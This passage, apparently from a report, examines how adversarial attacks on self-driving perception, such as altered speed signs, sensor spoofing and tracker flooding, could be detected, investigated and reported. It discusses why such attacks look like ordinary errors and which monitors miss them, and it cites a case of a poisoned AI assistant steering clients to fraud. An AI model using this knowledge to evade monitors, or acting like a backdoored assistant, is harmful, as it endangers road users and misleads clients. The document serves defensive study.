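A car stores a fault code when it detects a condition that its engineers defined in advance, such as a disconnected camera or a voltage outside its normal range. A recognised speed limit of 80 does not trigger a fault code, even if it is wrong. It is a valid output in the right format, so the next stage of the software accepts it.

A classifier's confidence score doesn't help much in detecting an attack. The classifier computes it from its internal scores for the possible labels, so it reflects how far one label outscores the others, not how often the classifier is right in similar conditions. Designers of adversarial inputs commonly aim for a high score on the wrong label, so a misread sign can come with a score of 0.97. A workshop that reads the fault codes the next day will then find no fault. Engineers can add software that checks for implausible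 readings while the car drives, but this is separate from the fault codes.

### What the recorders have to keep

An event data recorder, or EDR, stores a short stretch of driving data around a crash. The US regulation's definition, reproduced by CustomsMobile, expressly excludes audio and video. NHTSA's *Event Data Recorders* (2026), the rule in force since June, lists 15 items that every recorder must store, including data on the vehicle's speed, the accelerator and brake pedals, the driver's seat belt, the airbags and the force of the impact. Steering input, anti-lock braking and stability control are on a second list, which applies only if the manufacturer chooses to record them.

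Neither list includes camera images, recognised signs, detected objects or the on/off status of driver assistance, although NHTSA has observed that some manufacturers store the status and activation of such systems anyway. The only warning lamp on the lists is the airbag lamp.

The recorder also saves data from only a very short period. It constantly overwrites a temporary buffer and keeps the contents only if a trigger occurs. Under the US regulation, the trigger is a change in speed of at least 8 km/h within 150 milliseconds, or the firing of an airbag or similar device. Full emergency braking changes a car's speed by only about 5 km/h in that time, so a car that brakes fully for an obstacle that isn't there will not trigger the recorder unless something hits it.

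For most cars on the road, the required recording covers the last five seconds before a crash, at two samples a second. NHTSA is extending this to 20 seconds at ten samples a second. Manufacturers must meet the new requirement in 25% of their recorder-equipped vehicles from September 2028 and in all of them from September 2031, with later dates for small manufacturers. NHTSA had set a September 2027 deadline for every car, but postponed it after manufacturers objected that they would have to redesign hardware midway through a model's life. It had estimated that the upgrade would cost between $0.87 and $2.20 per recorder.

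In the crash on the country road, the car takes about eight seconds to accelerate from 50 to 80 km/h and reaches the bend some 24 seconds after the sign. A recording of the last five seconds would show a steady 80 km/h, which looks like ordinary speeding. A 20-second recording would start about four seconds after the sign and show the speed rising from roughly 65 to 80 km/h with the driver's foot off the accelerator. An investigator could conclude that cruise control had probably accelerated the car, which would support the driver's account. But the recording would still not show what speed limit the camera had read, and a driver who had set the cruise control to 80 by hand would produce the same recording.

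Access to the recorder's data is also limited, because the data legally belongs to the car's owner and anyone else needs the owner's permission or one of several statutory exceptions. NHTSA doesn't require manufacturers to fit a recorder. Its rule applies only to vehicles that have one, though a road-safety group that commented on the rule said over 99% do.

Automated driving systems can have a second device, the data storage system for automated driving (DSSAD), to establish who was driving. NHTSA describes its contents as timestamped flags that distinguish human from machine operation. No US rule requires a DSSAD. In May 2026 NHTSA declined to adopt an engineering standard for these devices and pointed to international work on a global regulation for automated driving that may include such a requirement.

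UN Regulation No. 157, under which manufacturers obtain approval for Level 3 lane keeping, requires a data storage system for automated driving (DSSAD). It logs events such as the system's activation, a request for the driver to take over, an emergency manoeuvre and a detected collision. UN Regulation No. 160 covers crash recorders and requires much the same kind of data as the US rule. Neither regulation requires the car to keep camera frames or the outputs of its recognition models. A DSSAD entry can therefore show that the system was driving at 14:03, but not how it classified the sign. A Level 2 car, such as the one on the country road, would not need a DSSAD.

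Everything beyond this is up to the manufacturer. Eight cameras at 30 images a second produce 14,400 images a minute, so no car keeps them all for long. Companies can save clips, and robotaxi operators evidently save some, since footage from Waymo's cars helped identify the man who slashed their tyres. But someone has to decide in advance which moments to save, and a calm drive past a misread sign is a less obvious choice than a hard stop or a crash.

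The alteration to the sign may disappear too. An attacker can take a sticker down after an hour, and a projected image leaves no trace once the projector is off. Rain can also remove a sticker, and a road crew may replace the sign simply because it looks damaged. Unless someone photographs the sign first, replacing it removes the only evidence that doesn't depend on the manufacturer.

### Ordinary errors as cover

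Even when somebody notices and records an error caused by an attack, it is one among many innocent errors. A Tesla on Autopilot once braked hard because it recognised a stop sign pictured on a roadside billboard. Feng, Ye and colleagues (2024) use this case in *ROCAS* to show how a harmless object can cause an accident. The stop-sign T-shirt in Arizona had much the same effect, and the two cases differ only in why the picture was there.

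Driverless cars make ordinary errors on a larger scale, and an attack can be mistaken for one of them. On 8 July 2026 NHTSA (2026) wrote to the developers of driverless systems about a "clear pattern" of interference with police, firefighters and ambulances. It had documented cars that drove into active emergency scenes or blocked emergency vehicles. Others failed to recognise or respond to flashing lights, flares, smoke, fire and traffic cones. NHTSA rejected the idea that emergency scenes are rare "edge cases" and called the failure a "functional insufficiency".

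That term also has a technical meaning in ISO 21448, the standard for performance limits in systems that work as designed, where it refers to the weaknesses the standard covers. So the regulator has classed these failures as ordinary errors, and nothing in the letter suggests that it should have done otherwise. The letter doesn't mention deliberate interference with the cars' perception. It is a call to action rather than a binding rule, and it names no company and sets no performance standard, according to a law firm's commentary (Mondaq, 2026).

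Suppose someone now altered a few traffic cones so that a robotaxi's detector missed them, and the car drove into a closed lane. This would happen a few months after the regulator told the whole industry that its cars miss cones. The company's engineers would probably add the case to the training data without investigating further. That is a sensible way to make the next car safer, but it would also mean treating the attack as another example of a known weakness.

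Taking an attack for an ordinary error is a reasonable mistake because attacks can be so rare. In an invented example, cars misread 10,000 signs in a year, and attackers caused 10 of those errors. Before looking at any evidence, an investigator should put the chance of an attack at 1 in 1,000. If attacks and ordinary errors leave identical logs, reading the log doesn't change that estimate. Only evidence that is more common in attacks than in ordinary errors can raise it. If investigators find a pattern of marks that turns up 500 times as often in attacks, the chance rises to about one in three. Assuming an ordinary error is therefore correct in 9,990 of the 10,000 cases, but an investigator who always assumes one will miss all 10 attacks.

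### Replaying the scene with one thing changed

If enough data survives, investigators can rebuild the scene in a simulator, change one element and check whether the error goes away. ROCAS automates this, and its developers believe it is the first root-cause search designed for automated driving systems.

Their worked example is a simulated car that stopped for no apparent reason in a roundabout. It ran LAV, an open-source research system. One of LAV's models looks at the camera image and estimates the probability that the car should brake, for example for a red light. A red truck ahead pushed this estimate to around 0.2, and the software brakes for anything above 0.1. ROCAS works towards that explanation in four steps:

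1. **Replay.** The tool uses the logged positions of the car and the objects around it to repeat the accident in the simulator.
2. **Change the surroundings.** It leaves the car's software alone and alters nearby objects, with priority for those that are close and straight ahead. It looks for the smallest change that prevents the accident. When it removes the red truck, the car drives on, so the truck is the trigger.
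3. **Compare the two runs.** There is now one run with the accident and a very similar one without it. The parts of a driving system send each other messages, and the tool scores how much these differ between the runs, from 0 for identical to 1 for completely different. It then works backwards from the brakes and picks out the part whose messages diverged first in the lead-up to the accident.
4. **Change the settings.** The truck goes back in, and the tool varies only the settings of the part it has picked out. Raising the braking threshold to 0.5 gets the car through the roundabout. Raising its maximum speed makes no difference.

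More formally, let *E*(*c*, *p*) be 1 if settings *c* and surroundings *p* lead to an accident and 0 if they don't. For an accident with *E*(*c*, *p*) = 1, the tool looks for

- the smallest change Δ*p* for which *E*(*c*, *p* + Δ*p*) = 0, which identifies the trigger
- the smallest change Δ*c* for which *E*(*c* + Δ*c*, *p*) = 0, which identifies the faulty setting

In both searches, the traffic must move almost exactly as before until shortly before the accident, though for the settings only the car's own path has to match. Without this condition, the tool could prevent every accident by leaving the car parked.

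Feng and colleagues tested ROCAS on 144 simulated accidents of 12 types, taken from earlier research that had confirmed their causes. Most involved Apollo, Baidu's driving system. The tool found a trigger for all 12 types and a faulty setting for ten. The other two types, which accounted for seven accidents, came from missing features, such as a way to avoid being hit from the side, so there was no setting to correct. Apollo has 1,114 settings, and Step 3 cut the number to search by 85.8% on average. A search without that step found nothing in 12 hours.

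None of the 12 types involves an altered sign or a spoofed sensor, and ROCAS would be hard to use on the country road case. The tool rebuilds the scene from the positions and outlines of objects, not from the original images. If the log contained "speed limit 80", the simulator would show a clean 80 sign without the marks that caused the error. The tool can change vehicles, pedestrians, cones, buildings, plants, traffic lights and weather, but not road signs. Investigators would have to add a faithful copy of the altered sign, which requires a saved camera image or the sign itself.

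The last step also biases the analysis towards an innocent explanation, because it always searches for a setting that would have prevented the accident. If somebody had painted that truck red on purpose to stop the car, ROCAS would report the same result, a red truck and a braking threshold that was too low. That result helps an engineer prevent a repeat, but an investigator who reads no further will record the attack as a configuration error.

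Systems that turn sensor data directly into driving commands are even harder to diagnose because they have no separate parts to compare. ROCAS can identify the trigger in these systems, but not the part or setting responsible. All the tests took place in simulation because companies treat data on real accidents as proprietary.

Storage looks like a smaller obstacle. The records that ROCAS needs took up about 30 MB for the last 30 seconds before an accident. At that rate, an hour of driving would take 3.6 GB, so a car could easily keep the last few minutes of its models' outputs, even if it couldn't keep every image.

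### Testing the recovered sign

The most direct evidence is the sign itself. If the police or the road authority still have it, investigators can put it back up and drive the same model of car past it, then do the same with a clean sign. If the dashboard shows 80 on every pass with the altered sign and 50 on every pass with the clean one, the alteration almost certainly caused the error. Investigators don't need access to the car's software for this test.

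A third sign, with random marks covering about as much of the surface as the originals, would make the test more informative. If the car misreads this sign too, nearly any damage would have had the same effect, and the original marks need not have been made by someone who knew how to cause the error. If the car reads it correctly, the arrangement of the original marks mattered, which is some evidence that they were designed to cause the error.

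The light and speed of the original drive also matter, for the reasons given in the car-park roof case. The software version may matter even more. If the manufacturer has updated the car since the incident, the test uses a different model, so a correct reading proves little about the original error.

### How much the investigator can reach

That problem is central to Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, a process model for investigating AI systems after an incident, published in August. It divides an investigation into collection, preservation, analysis and reporting. What is possible in each phase depends mainly on how much of the system the investigator can get at:

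| Access | What the investigator has | Who this might be for a car |
|---|---|---|
| White box | The model's internals and its training data | The company that trained the sign recogniser |
| Grey box | Logs and configuration, but not the model's internals | A carmaker that buys its camera system from a supplier |
| Black box | Only inputs, outputs and visible behaviour | Police, an insurer, an outside researcher |

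The paper's running example is an AI assistant at a financial firm that starts to steer clients towards a fraudulent product. The right-hand column above adapts it to cars. The company that supplied the model traces the behaviour to poisoned training examples with high confidence. The financial firm reconstructs part of what happened from its logs and reaches medium confidence. The regulator can demonstrate the harmful behaviour but can't tell which of the possible causes was responsible, and its confidence is low. The case is invented, so these levels only illustrate the argument. Dehghantanha and Homayoun call the workflow a first scaffold, not a validated standard.

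They also rank nine kinds of evidence by how quickly they disappear. The contents of the AI chip's memory go first, sometimes within a single request. Logs are in the middle, and the model and its training data last longest. The short-lived evidence survives only if somebody set up logging beforehand, and the company that built the model holds most of the durable evidence, which leaves the driver on the country road with neither. The ranking covers only the AI system itself, so for a car investigators would have to add the sign, which may last for months or be gone by the evening.

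The paper proposes dealing with updates through a verifiable, timestamped link between a behaviour and the exact model version that produced it. Without this link, an outsider has to assume that the model under test is the one that made the error. Some AI systems also give different outputs for the same input, so a replay that doesn't reproduce the error doesn't prove that the error had another cause.

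Dehghantanha and Homayoun include a null hypothesis among the possible causes, "benign but harmful behavior", in which a model produces a harmful output while working as intended and without being attacked. Including it stops investigators from treating every incident as an attack. Their list of attacks includes poisoned data, hidden backdoors and malicious instructions to language models, but not an altered object in front of a camera, which is the obvious addition for cars.

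Assuming by default that there was no attack can also lead investigators to the wrong conclusion. An investigator who finds no evidence of an attack should report "no attack" only if such evidence would probably have survived. For the misread sign, it would not have, because no image was saved and the software may have changed since. The finding should be "cause undetermined", but people completing incident forms and insurance files tend to feel pressed for a definite answer, and "perception error" is the easiest one to give.

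### From a misled model to an intention

Suppose investigators have the sign and the right software version, and the car misreads the sign 20 times out of 20 but never misreads a clean one. This proves that the marks on the sign misled the model. The same test would also show that the billboard and the red truck misled it. An attack also requires that somebody meant the model to err, and no test on the car can establish this.

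The object itself can provide some evidence of intent. Marks that are much better at causing errors than random marks of the same size suggest that someone designed them, especially if they match a published method. The same marks on five signs along one road would be hard to explain as an accident. But even skilfully designed marks don't prove intent to attack, because the sign could be left over from a research test.

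A crude alteration is just as ambiguous, because a teenager who has never heard of sign recognition could put a small sticker like McAfee's on a sign. An attacker who wants to stay hidden has good reason to choose something that looks like ordinary vandalism.

Beyond the object itself, evidence of intent is what detectives usually look for, such as messages, purchases, a witness, a posted video or a motive for wanting that particular car to speed. It may be hard to establish the purpose of the marks without finding the person who made them, and the police would have to put real effort into that search over what looks like a sticker on a road sign.

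## Automatic detection in the car and across the fleet

Police officers and engineers examine a sign only after something has drawn their attention to it. Drivers rarely alert them, so software has to, either in the car or on a server that compares data from many cars. Such a detector is judged by its detection rate, the share of attacks that set it off, and its false-alarm rate, the share of harmless cases that do. Most detectors score how suspicious the data looks and raise an alarm when the score exceeds a chosen threshold. A lower threshold catches more attacks but causes more false alarms.

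Researchers often summarise a detector's performance with the AUC (area under the curve), which doesn't depend on the threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless case. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. The AUC is useful for comparing detectors, but it doesn't give the false-alarm rate, which matters a great deal when attacks are rare.

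### Agreement between sensors

If a camera model detects a pedestrian ten metres ahead and the lidar measures only empty road there, one of them is wrong. A detector can compare the two results and raise an alarm when they conflict. Both sensors must cover the same area, be able to register the object, and be closely aligned in time and position.

A car with only cameras can compare their overlapping views. *AD²* (2026) proposes a classifier that checks images from three overlapping cameras at two successive moments for inconsistencies between views or between moments. It learns from labelled examples, so it may do worse on kinds of attack that those examples don't include.

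Neither comparison would reveal that the sign on the country road had been altered. Lidar can detect the sign but generally can't read the number on it, and every camera that films the sign captures the same misleading marks.

An attacker who knows about the comparison can also try to mislead both sensors in the same way. *Cross-Modal Phantom* (2026) tests this on 400 scenes from KITTI, a public driving dataset. Inserting an image patch and a matching cluster of lidar points at the same position deceived a model that merges the two kinds of data 85.5% of the time. The researchers simulated the sensor data and built no spoofing equipment, so it remains unclear how precisely anyone could align the two signals on a moving car. The attack targeted a perception model, not an alarm, but an alarm that only compares camera with lidar would have missed it because the two agreed.

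### Consistency over time

Real objects persist from one image to the next and move in ways that fit their type, so a detector can flag objects that don't. *SoK: How Sensor Attacks Disrupt Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) cites a 2023 paper on such a detector, *That Person Moves Like a Car*. If a model labels something a pedestrian while it travels along the lane at 50 km/h, the label is probably wrong. This check needs a tracker and a description of how each type of object normally moves. It helps little with signs, since 50 and 80 signs are both stationary, and it misses any error that stays the same from image to image. Flickering detections aren't a reliable warning either, because models often fail to detect an unaltered sign for a few images.

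Another approach checks whether the sensors are synchronized. *Temporal Misalignment Attacks against Multimodal Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2025) addresses attacks that disturb the timing of sensor data, so that the car combines an image from one moment with distance measurements from another. Its detector learns what properly timed data looks like and flags departures from it. It did worse when the timing changed at random, with an AUC of 0.918 on KITTI and 0.881 on nuScenes, another public driving dataset.

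An AUC gives only a rough estimate of the false-alarm rate. If the scores for attacks and for harmless data followed bell curves of equal width, a detector with an AUC of 0.918 that was set to catch 90% of attacks would also flag about 25% of harmless data. The researchers warn that detectors trained on a narrow range of timing patterns may fail in unfamiliar driving conditions or against attackers who adapt to them.

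Some protections work without recognising an attack. *TrackShield* (2026) addresses attacks that flood a car's tracker with false objects until it can no longer process images in time. Camera perception commonly has 33 to 100 milliseconds per image. The software monitors how fast the list of tracked objects grows and sets a hard cap on how many objects and candidates the tracker handles at each stage. The cap keeps the tracker on time even if the monitor misses the attack, though false objects may still crowd out real ones.

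### Physics and maps

A car's speed and steering angle largely determine how fast it should turn. In *An Anomaly Behavior Analysis Framework for Securing Autonomous Vehicle Perception*, Abrar and Hariri (2023) describe normal motion using a simplified model with one front and one rear wheel, then use a classifier to find driving records that don't fit. They tested this method on a model car 39 cm long by blinding its depth camera with a laser while it drove and braked for obstacles. The laser technique came from earlier research, so it wasn't designed to evade this detector.

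The method can reveal an attack only if the car behaves abnormally. It would miss the attack on the country road, because accelerating from 50 to 80 km/h is normal after an 80 sign.

*Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* proposes detecting attacks from computing load and image rate as well as steering data, because different attacks on its small research cars left different combinations of traces. However, projected lane markings and falsified steering commands left the same combination, a large steering deviation with a normal load. The researchers could also compare the steering with normal driving on the same course, but a car on an unfamiliar road has no such baseline.

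A map that gives the limit as 50 would immediately expose the misread sign, but only if the map is current and the car knows which road it is on. Maps and cameras also disagree for ordinary reasons, such as roadworks or a new limit. *Assessing the Impact of Fleet Size on Crowdsourced Mapping* (Badibanga Kalenda, Bonnifait and Mittet, 2026) gives 95% as a typical rate at which front cameras recognise a sign's type correctly. At that rate, a car that passes 20 signs a day would disagree with a perfect map about once a day without any attack.

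### Unusual inputs and unusual model activity

Software can also alter the image slightly, run the model again and compare the results. A little blurring should not change the result for a genuine sign but may change it for an attacker's finely tuned pattern, so a changed result is a warning of a possible attack.

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Adversarial Perception Attacks and Defense Methods on Autonomous Driving Systems*, tested such filters as protection rather than as alarms, but their results also show a problem for alarms. They used the model from OpenPilot, Comma.ai's driver-assistance system, to estimate the distance to the car ahead in recorded videos. Under one attack, a filter that makes random changes to the image cut the average error for cars within 20 metres from 18.3 metres to 4.6. The researchers also applied the filter to images with plain random noise,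 which had hardly affected the estimates. For cars 60 to 80 metres away, the filter raised the average error on these images from 0.14 metres to about 24. An alarm that goes off when filtering changes the estimate would therefore go off on these images too.

Other detectors monitor activity inside the model. The layers of a neural network pass large sets of numbers to each other, and these may look different when the model is making an error. *TRIM* (2026) reduces them to five statistics for each set and examines how these develop over several frames. Its developers tested it on nuScenes with a model that finds objects in lidar data, and it reached an AUC of 0.704. When they set it to catch 95% of the cases in which the model had missed an object, the false-alarm rate was 75.9%. (The bell-curve conversion would have predicted 81%.)

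*TRIM*'s developers conclude that practical deployment "remains an open challenge". *TRIM* is designed to detect a model's ordinary misses, so these figures don't show how it would perform against an attacker, let alone one who knew about the monitor. It also needs access to the model's internals, which a carmaker that buys a finished camera system may not have.

### Comparing many cars

A single car can't easily distinguish a new speed limit from an altered sign. A manufacturer with thousands of cars on the same roads has more evidence, because it can compare what they recognised at the same place.

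Badibanga Kalenda and colleagues, from Renault and a French university, describe how this works for maps. Each car compares the signs it recognises with its own map and reports any difference to a server. The server then sends a "job request" to cars entering the area, and they upload the signs they recognise until the data is good enough to correct the map. The researchers simulated this on 1.2 km of urban road with 33 signs. A score that penalises both missing and invented signs rose from about 0.75 with five cars to about 0.95 with more than 25, and around 30 journeys were enough for a good map.

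That result depends on the cars' errors being independent. When a simulated car misreads a sign, the software picks a wrong type at random, so the mistakes of 30 cars largely cancel out. But an altered sign can cause the same mistake in many cars. In the country-road case, the server might receive 30 reports of an 80 limit, treat them as a real change and send the new limit to every car in the area, including cars whose own cameras would have read the sign correctly.

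Disagreement between cars with different software is a better sign of an attack. On the car-park roof, two cars recognised stop signs, and two stickers hid the sign from only one of them. If one camera system reads a sign as 80 and two others read it as 50 on the same afternoon, the road authority probably hasn't changed the limit. But this comparison requires several camera systems to pass the sign, and in practice may require manufacturers to share data. An official list of speed limits would serve the same purpose wherever the authority keeps it up to date.

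Clusters of driver corrections are another possible signal. If drivers normally brake within five seconds of a particular sign on 1% of passes, chance alone would produce 10 or more such corrections in about one of every 13 million sets of 100 passes. A speed trap or a fallen branch could also cause a cluster, so the server would need to check whether the cars had accelerated first. The signal depends on drivers noticing the car's mistake, and most participants in the online survey did not notice that the car had overshot the stop sign. It is also unavailable in robotaxis, which have no driver.

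Abrar and Hariri object that comparisons between cars require another car within radio range. Making the comparisons on a server removes that requirement but adds a delay, so it may protect later cars but not the first to pass the sign. If an attacker targets a single car and then takes the sign down, the server has no other car's observations of the sign to compare.

### What security operations centres collect

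Manufacturers have set up vehicle security operations centres in recent years, partly because they have a legal duty to monitor for attacks. The centres receive security events from cars and combine them with other information, such as maintenance records. The standards and designs for these centres deal mainly with networks and software.

AUTOSAR, a widely used standard for vehicle software, includes a list of events intended for these centres. Its *Technical Report on Security Events Specification* (2025) groups the detailed entries under communication, cryptography, diagnostics, access management, secure start-up and software updates. Typical events are a blocked network packet, an invalid certificate or the deletion of stored fault codes. None of the groups covers perception. One event covers signals with an "unexpected value", but a speed limit misread as 80 is still a normal value.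 The list also includes failed checks on the messages that synchronise the car's clocks, which might reveal some of the timing attacks described above.

Yekta, Loza and colleagues (2025) explain in *From ECU to VSOC* that cars can't send everything because computing, storage and connectivity are limited, so engineers must choose in advance which events to log. They studied attacks through the diagnostic interface, which workshops use to test cars and update their software. The AUTOSAR events allowed full logging of 20 of 53 known attack techniques and partial logging of another 10.

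Most of the 53 also require information the car doesn't have. For example, a car can log that someone opened a privileged diagnostic session, but only the manufacturer's records show whether the car was due for a service. Perception alarms would need a similar check against records of roadworks and new speed limits. The researchers assessed their methods on paper and left tests on real vehicles to future work.

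One of their checks could catch tampering with a learned component. The car calculates a digital fingerprint of newly installed software, and the centre compares it with the fingerprints of authorised versions. This would reveal that an intruder had replaced the sign recogniser's file, but not that someone had corrupted the training data before the manufacturer released the model, because the fingerprints would still match. The researchers also recommend monitoring forums, research papers and news for reports of attacks. Such monitoring could alert a centre to something like the stop-sign T-shirt, but only because its wearer published a video.

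Mayer, Volkersdorfer and colleagues (2024), in *Vehicle Security Operations Center for Cooperative, Connected and Automated Mobility*, describe earlier designs that relied on logs from the car's internal network and alerts from intrusion detectors. They recommend also monitoring the car's surroundings, and list spoofed satellite navigation and manipulated traffic lights among the threats. Their design also includes a forensic component that preserves evidence for court. Individual manufacturers may collect more data than these documents describe.

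Useful data may already reach manufacturers by another route. *Analyzing Privacy Implications of Data Collection in Android Automotive OS* (2024) examined cars from three unnamed manufacturers and found that one captured the car's speed about 20 times a second and also collected driver-assistance data. Comparing such a speed record with the map could show the sudden acceleration after the altered sign. But data collected for product development may not reach the people who look for attacks.

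### Two attacks among 20 million signs

As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose a million cars each pass 20 signs a day, and one encounter in ten million is an attack. The fleet then has 20 million encounters a day, of which two on average are attacks. If every car has a detector that catches 90% of attacks and raises a false alarm in only one of 10,000 harmless encounters, which is far better than *TRIM*, the fleet gets an average of 1.8 true alarms and about 2,000 false ones a day. Fewer than one alarm in a thousand is real.

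Where *p* is the share of encounters that are attacks, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-alarm rate:

- share of alarms that are real = *dp* / (*dp* + *f*(1 − *p*))

For half the alarms to be real, the two terms in the denominator must be equal, which gives

- *f* = *dp* / (1 − *p*) ≈ 0.9 × 0.0000001 = 0.00000009

This is about 9 false alarms in 100 million harmless encounters, a rate more than 1,000 times lower than the detector's. Catching every attack instead of 90% of them would hardly help, because it would add only 0.2 true alarms a day, and there would still be 2,000 false ones.

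Research datasets can hide this problem because they contain so many attacks. Attacks make up 49% of the entries in the dataset that Abrar and Hariri published. On data with that mix, more than 99.9% of the same detector's alarms would be real.

Small tests also can't establish such a low false-alarm rate. If a detector raises no false alarms in 400 harmless scenes, its false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 0.75%, at the 95% confidence level. A manufacturer would need about 33 million harmless encounters without a false alarm to show that the rate is below 9 in 100 million.

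A fleet this size passes that many signs in under two days. Nearly all of them are harmless, so the manufacturer can measure the false-alarm rate by treating every alarm as false. To measure the detection rate, it would have to plant altered signs of its own.

For the driver, the same false-alarm rate looks acceptable. At 20 signs a day, one error in 10,000 is one false alarm every 500 days. If the car responds mildly, for example by keeping its current speed and asking the driver to check the limit, a false alarm does little harm. *Temporal Misalignment Attacks against Multimodal Perception in Autonomous Driving* suggests similar responses when confidence is low, such as slowing down or leaving more space. A detector can therefore protect a car with much less accuracy than a manufacturer would need to tell which alarms were attacks. But if the car handles an attack without reporting it,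 there will be no record of the attempt.

### When a second car helps

Suppose the server counts an alarm only if the next car past the same sign also raises one. The 20 million encounters then form 10 million pairs. Assume the day's two attack encounters come from two consecutive cars passing the same altered sign. The chance that both detectors catch it is 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%. If false alarms are independent, both cars raise a false alarm in 1 of 100 million harmless pairs, so the fleet gets one false double alarm every ten days. About 89% of double alarms are then real.

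If the fleet requires alarms from three of five cars, the chance of catching an altered sign that all five pass rises to 99.1%. The calculated false-alarm rate is one in about 68 years, but this is unrealistically low because it assumes that the cars make errors independently. Cars with the same software tend to make the same mistakes, so a faded sign or a reflection that sets off the first car may well set off the next.

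Let *s* be the chance that the second car also raises a false alarm when the first one has. The results for pairs then depend almost entirely on *s*:

| Chance that the second car repeats a false alarm | False double alarms per day | Share of double alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 (independent errors) | 0.1 | 89% |
| About 1 in 1,200 | 0.8 | 50% |
| 1 in 10 | 100 | 0.8% |
| Every time | 1,000 | 0.08% |

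Half the double alarms can be real only if *s* is at most *d*²*p*/*f*, about 1 in 1,200. Two cars of the same model that pass a sign within minutes of each other, in the same light, would probably repeat each other's errors much more often than that. Cars with different cameras and software should repeat them less often, although dirt that makes a sign hard to read will affect most systems.

The manufacturer has to check an error tied to a particular place only once. If the same faded sign triggers a false alarm in every car, someone can look at one image and set the server to ignore later alarms there. The number of alarms should then fall as more of these signs are exempted. However, the server would also ignore alarms caused by an attacker altering an exempted sign, so the exemption should end whenever the sign's appearance changes.

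### Privacy, bandwidth and cost

Fleet monitoring requires cars to report what they recognised and where, which can reveal people's movements. In an interview for Bayern Innovativ's *When Mobility Goes Digital*, the security researcher Hans-Joachim Hof describes a case from late 2024 in which movement data from about 460,000 vehicles was compromised. He considers manufacturers' servers a more realistic target than the cars themselves.

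A common way to protect drivers' privacy is to avoid telling the server whose car sent a reading. Mayer and colleagues point to earlier work that replaces identities with pseudonyms to comply with European data protection law. A pseudonym offers limited protection if it stays attached to a long series of locations, because the places where a car spends its nights and working days can identify its owner. Cars could instead send readings that can't be linked to each other, but then the server couldn't easily tell whether two alarms came from two cars or one, and someone could flood it with invented reports. The system would need a way to confirm that reports come from different genuine cars without tracking any of them.

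Bandwidth is a serious limit for video but not for sign readings. A position, a speed limit, a time and a software version fit into about 100 bytes, so 20 signs a day come to 2 kB per car. The mapping system keeps larger uploads rare by using job requests, so cars send more data only when something at that location needs checking. A manufacturer could also request one image of the sign for each alarm. At 500 kB per image, 2,000 alarms a day would add about 1 GB a day across the fleet. The car would have to keep the image until the request arrived, and the image may also show passers-by.

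Staff would probably cost more than data. Mayer and colleagues expect people to verify their centre's decisions. Checking 2,000 daily alarms at ten minutes each would take more than 330 hours a day, or about 42 full-time shifts, to find fewer than two attacks. Automatic comparison with other cars and official speed limits would reduce this work a lot. It would also find damaged signs and outdated maps, which makes the system easier to justify to a manufacturer that has never recorded an attack.

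## What manufacturers must report, and to whom

Most reporting duties that apply to carmakers in December 2026 begin with a crash, an injury or a defect. The main exception comes from a UN regulation on vehicle cyber security, which requires manufacturers to report attacks as such. However, an altered road sign may not count as an attack under that regulation.

### The yearly report under UN Regulation 155

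UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025) sets the cyber security conditions for type approval, the official permission that a vehicle type needs before sale in countries that apply UN vehicle regulations. (UNECE is the UN's economic commission for Europe.) The United States does not apply these regulations. Three of the requirements matter for attacks on cars already in use:

- **Monitoring (paragraph 7.2.2.4).** The manufacturer must look continually for attacks, threats and vulnerabilities, including in vehicles after their first registration. It must be able to detect attacks from vehicle data and logs, while respecting drivers' privacy and consent.
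- **Detection and forensics (7.3.7).** The manufacturer must equip each vehicle type to detect and prevent attacks, and to provide data for analysing both attempted and successful ones.
- **Reporting (7.4.1).** At least once a year, the manufacturer must report the results of its monitoring, including relevant information on new attacks. It must also confirm that its protective measures still work.

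The forensic requirement could in principle fill the gaps left by crash recorders, but the regulation doesn't specify which data a car must keep or for how long. A manufacturer could probably satisfy an approval authority with logs of network messages and software changes, even if it kept no record of what the camera recognised.

The yearly report goes to the approval authority or to its technical service, the organisation that carries out tests for it. The regulation sets no deadline for reporting an individual attack. The manufacturer must report more often than once a year "if relevant", but the regulation doesn't define when that is. An attack in February could therefore go unreported until the following January. The word "new" is also open to interpretation, since a manufacturer might not regard the tenth altered sign of the same kind as a new attack.

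The authority must check the report and can order the manufacturer to fix any protection that no longer works. If the report is inadequate, the authority may withdraw the manufacturer's cyber security certificate, and its vehicle types can then lose their approval. The regulation doesn't require anyone to publish the report. Authorities share approvals with each other through a secure database, but the regulation doesn't extend this to the yearly reports.

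### Whether a printed sign is a cyber-attack

Regulation 155 defines cyber security as the condition in which vehicles and their functions "are protected from cyber threats to electrical or electronic components". It doesn't define "cyber threat" or "cyber-attack". Annex 5 lists the threats every manufacturer must consider, but no entry mentions road signs, cameras or machine learning.

One entry, number 32.1, comes close. It includes manipulating the information that a sensor collects, for example by using a magnet to tamper with the sensor connected to the gearbox. The sensor still measures the magnetic field correctly, but the magnet has changed that field, so the car misinterprets the reading, much as it does when a camera takes an accurate picture of an altered sign.

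Number 16.3 lists "interference with short range wireless systems or sensors", which could include cameras. The regulation defines a vulnerability as a weakness that a threat can exploit, so a sign recogniser that reads 80 when someone adds a few marks to a 50 sign has one. The annex also lists "safe operation of vehicle affected" as a possible result of an attack.

The context of these entries favours a narrower reading. The magnet appears under physical manipulation of the vehicle's systems, where the listed remedy is to prevent and detect unauthorised access, but an attacker can alter a road sign without access to the car. Entry 16.3 is in a group about connectivity, so "sensors" may mean only wireless ones, such as those that report tyre pressure. Its remedy is to secure systems with remote access.

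Another entry, 6.1, covers information from an untrusted source, but it fits a fake sign poorly. It belongs to a group on communication channels, and its remedy is to verify that messages are authentic, which a camera can't do with a painted sign. A manufacturer could also argue that marks on a sign don't threaten any "electrical or electronic component", since the camera and the computer both work normally. Mobileye took a similar position in 2020, when it said that it did not regard tricking its camera as an attack.

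The narrower reading has a weak point because Annex 5 is not a complete list. Manufacturers must also assess "any other relevant risk" and find another remedy if the listed ones don't fit a risk. Given the tests by McAfee, Tencent and Wang and colleagues, a manufacturer whose cars adjust their speed to what a camera reads can hardly argue that altered signs are not a relevant risk. The better view is therefore that the risk assessment must cover them.

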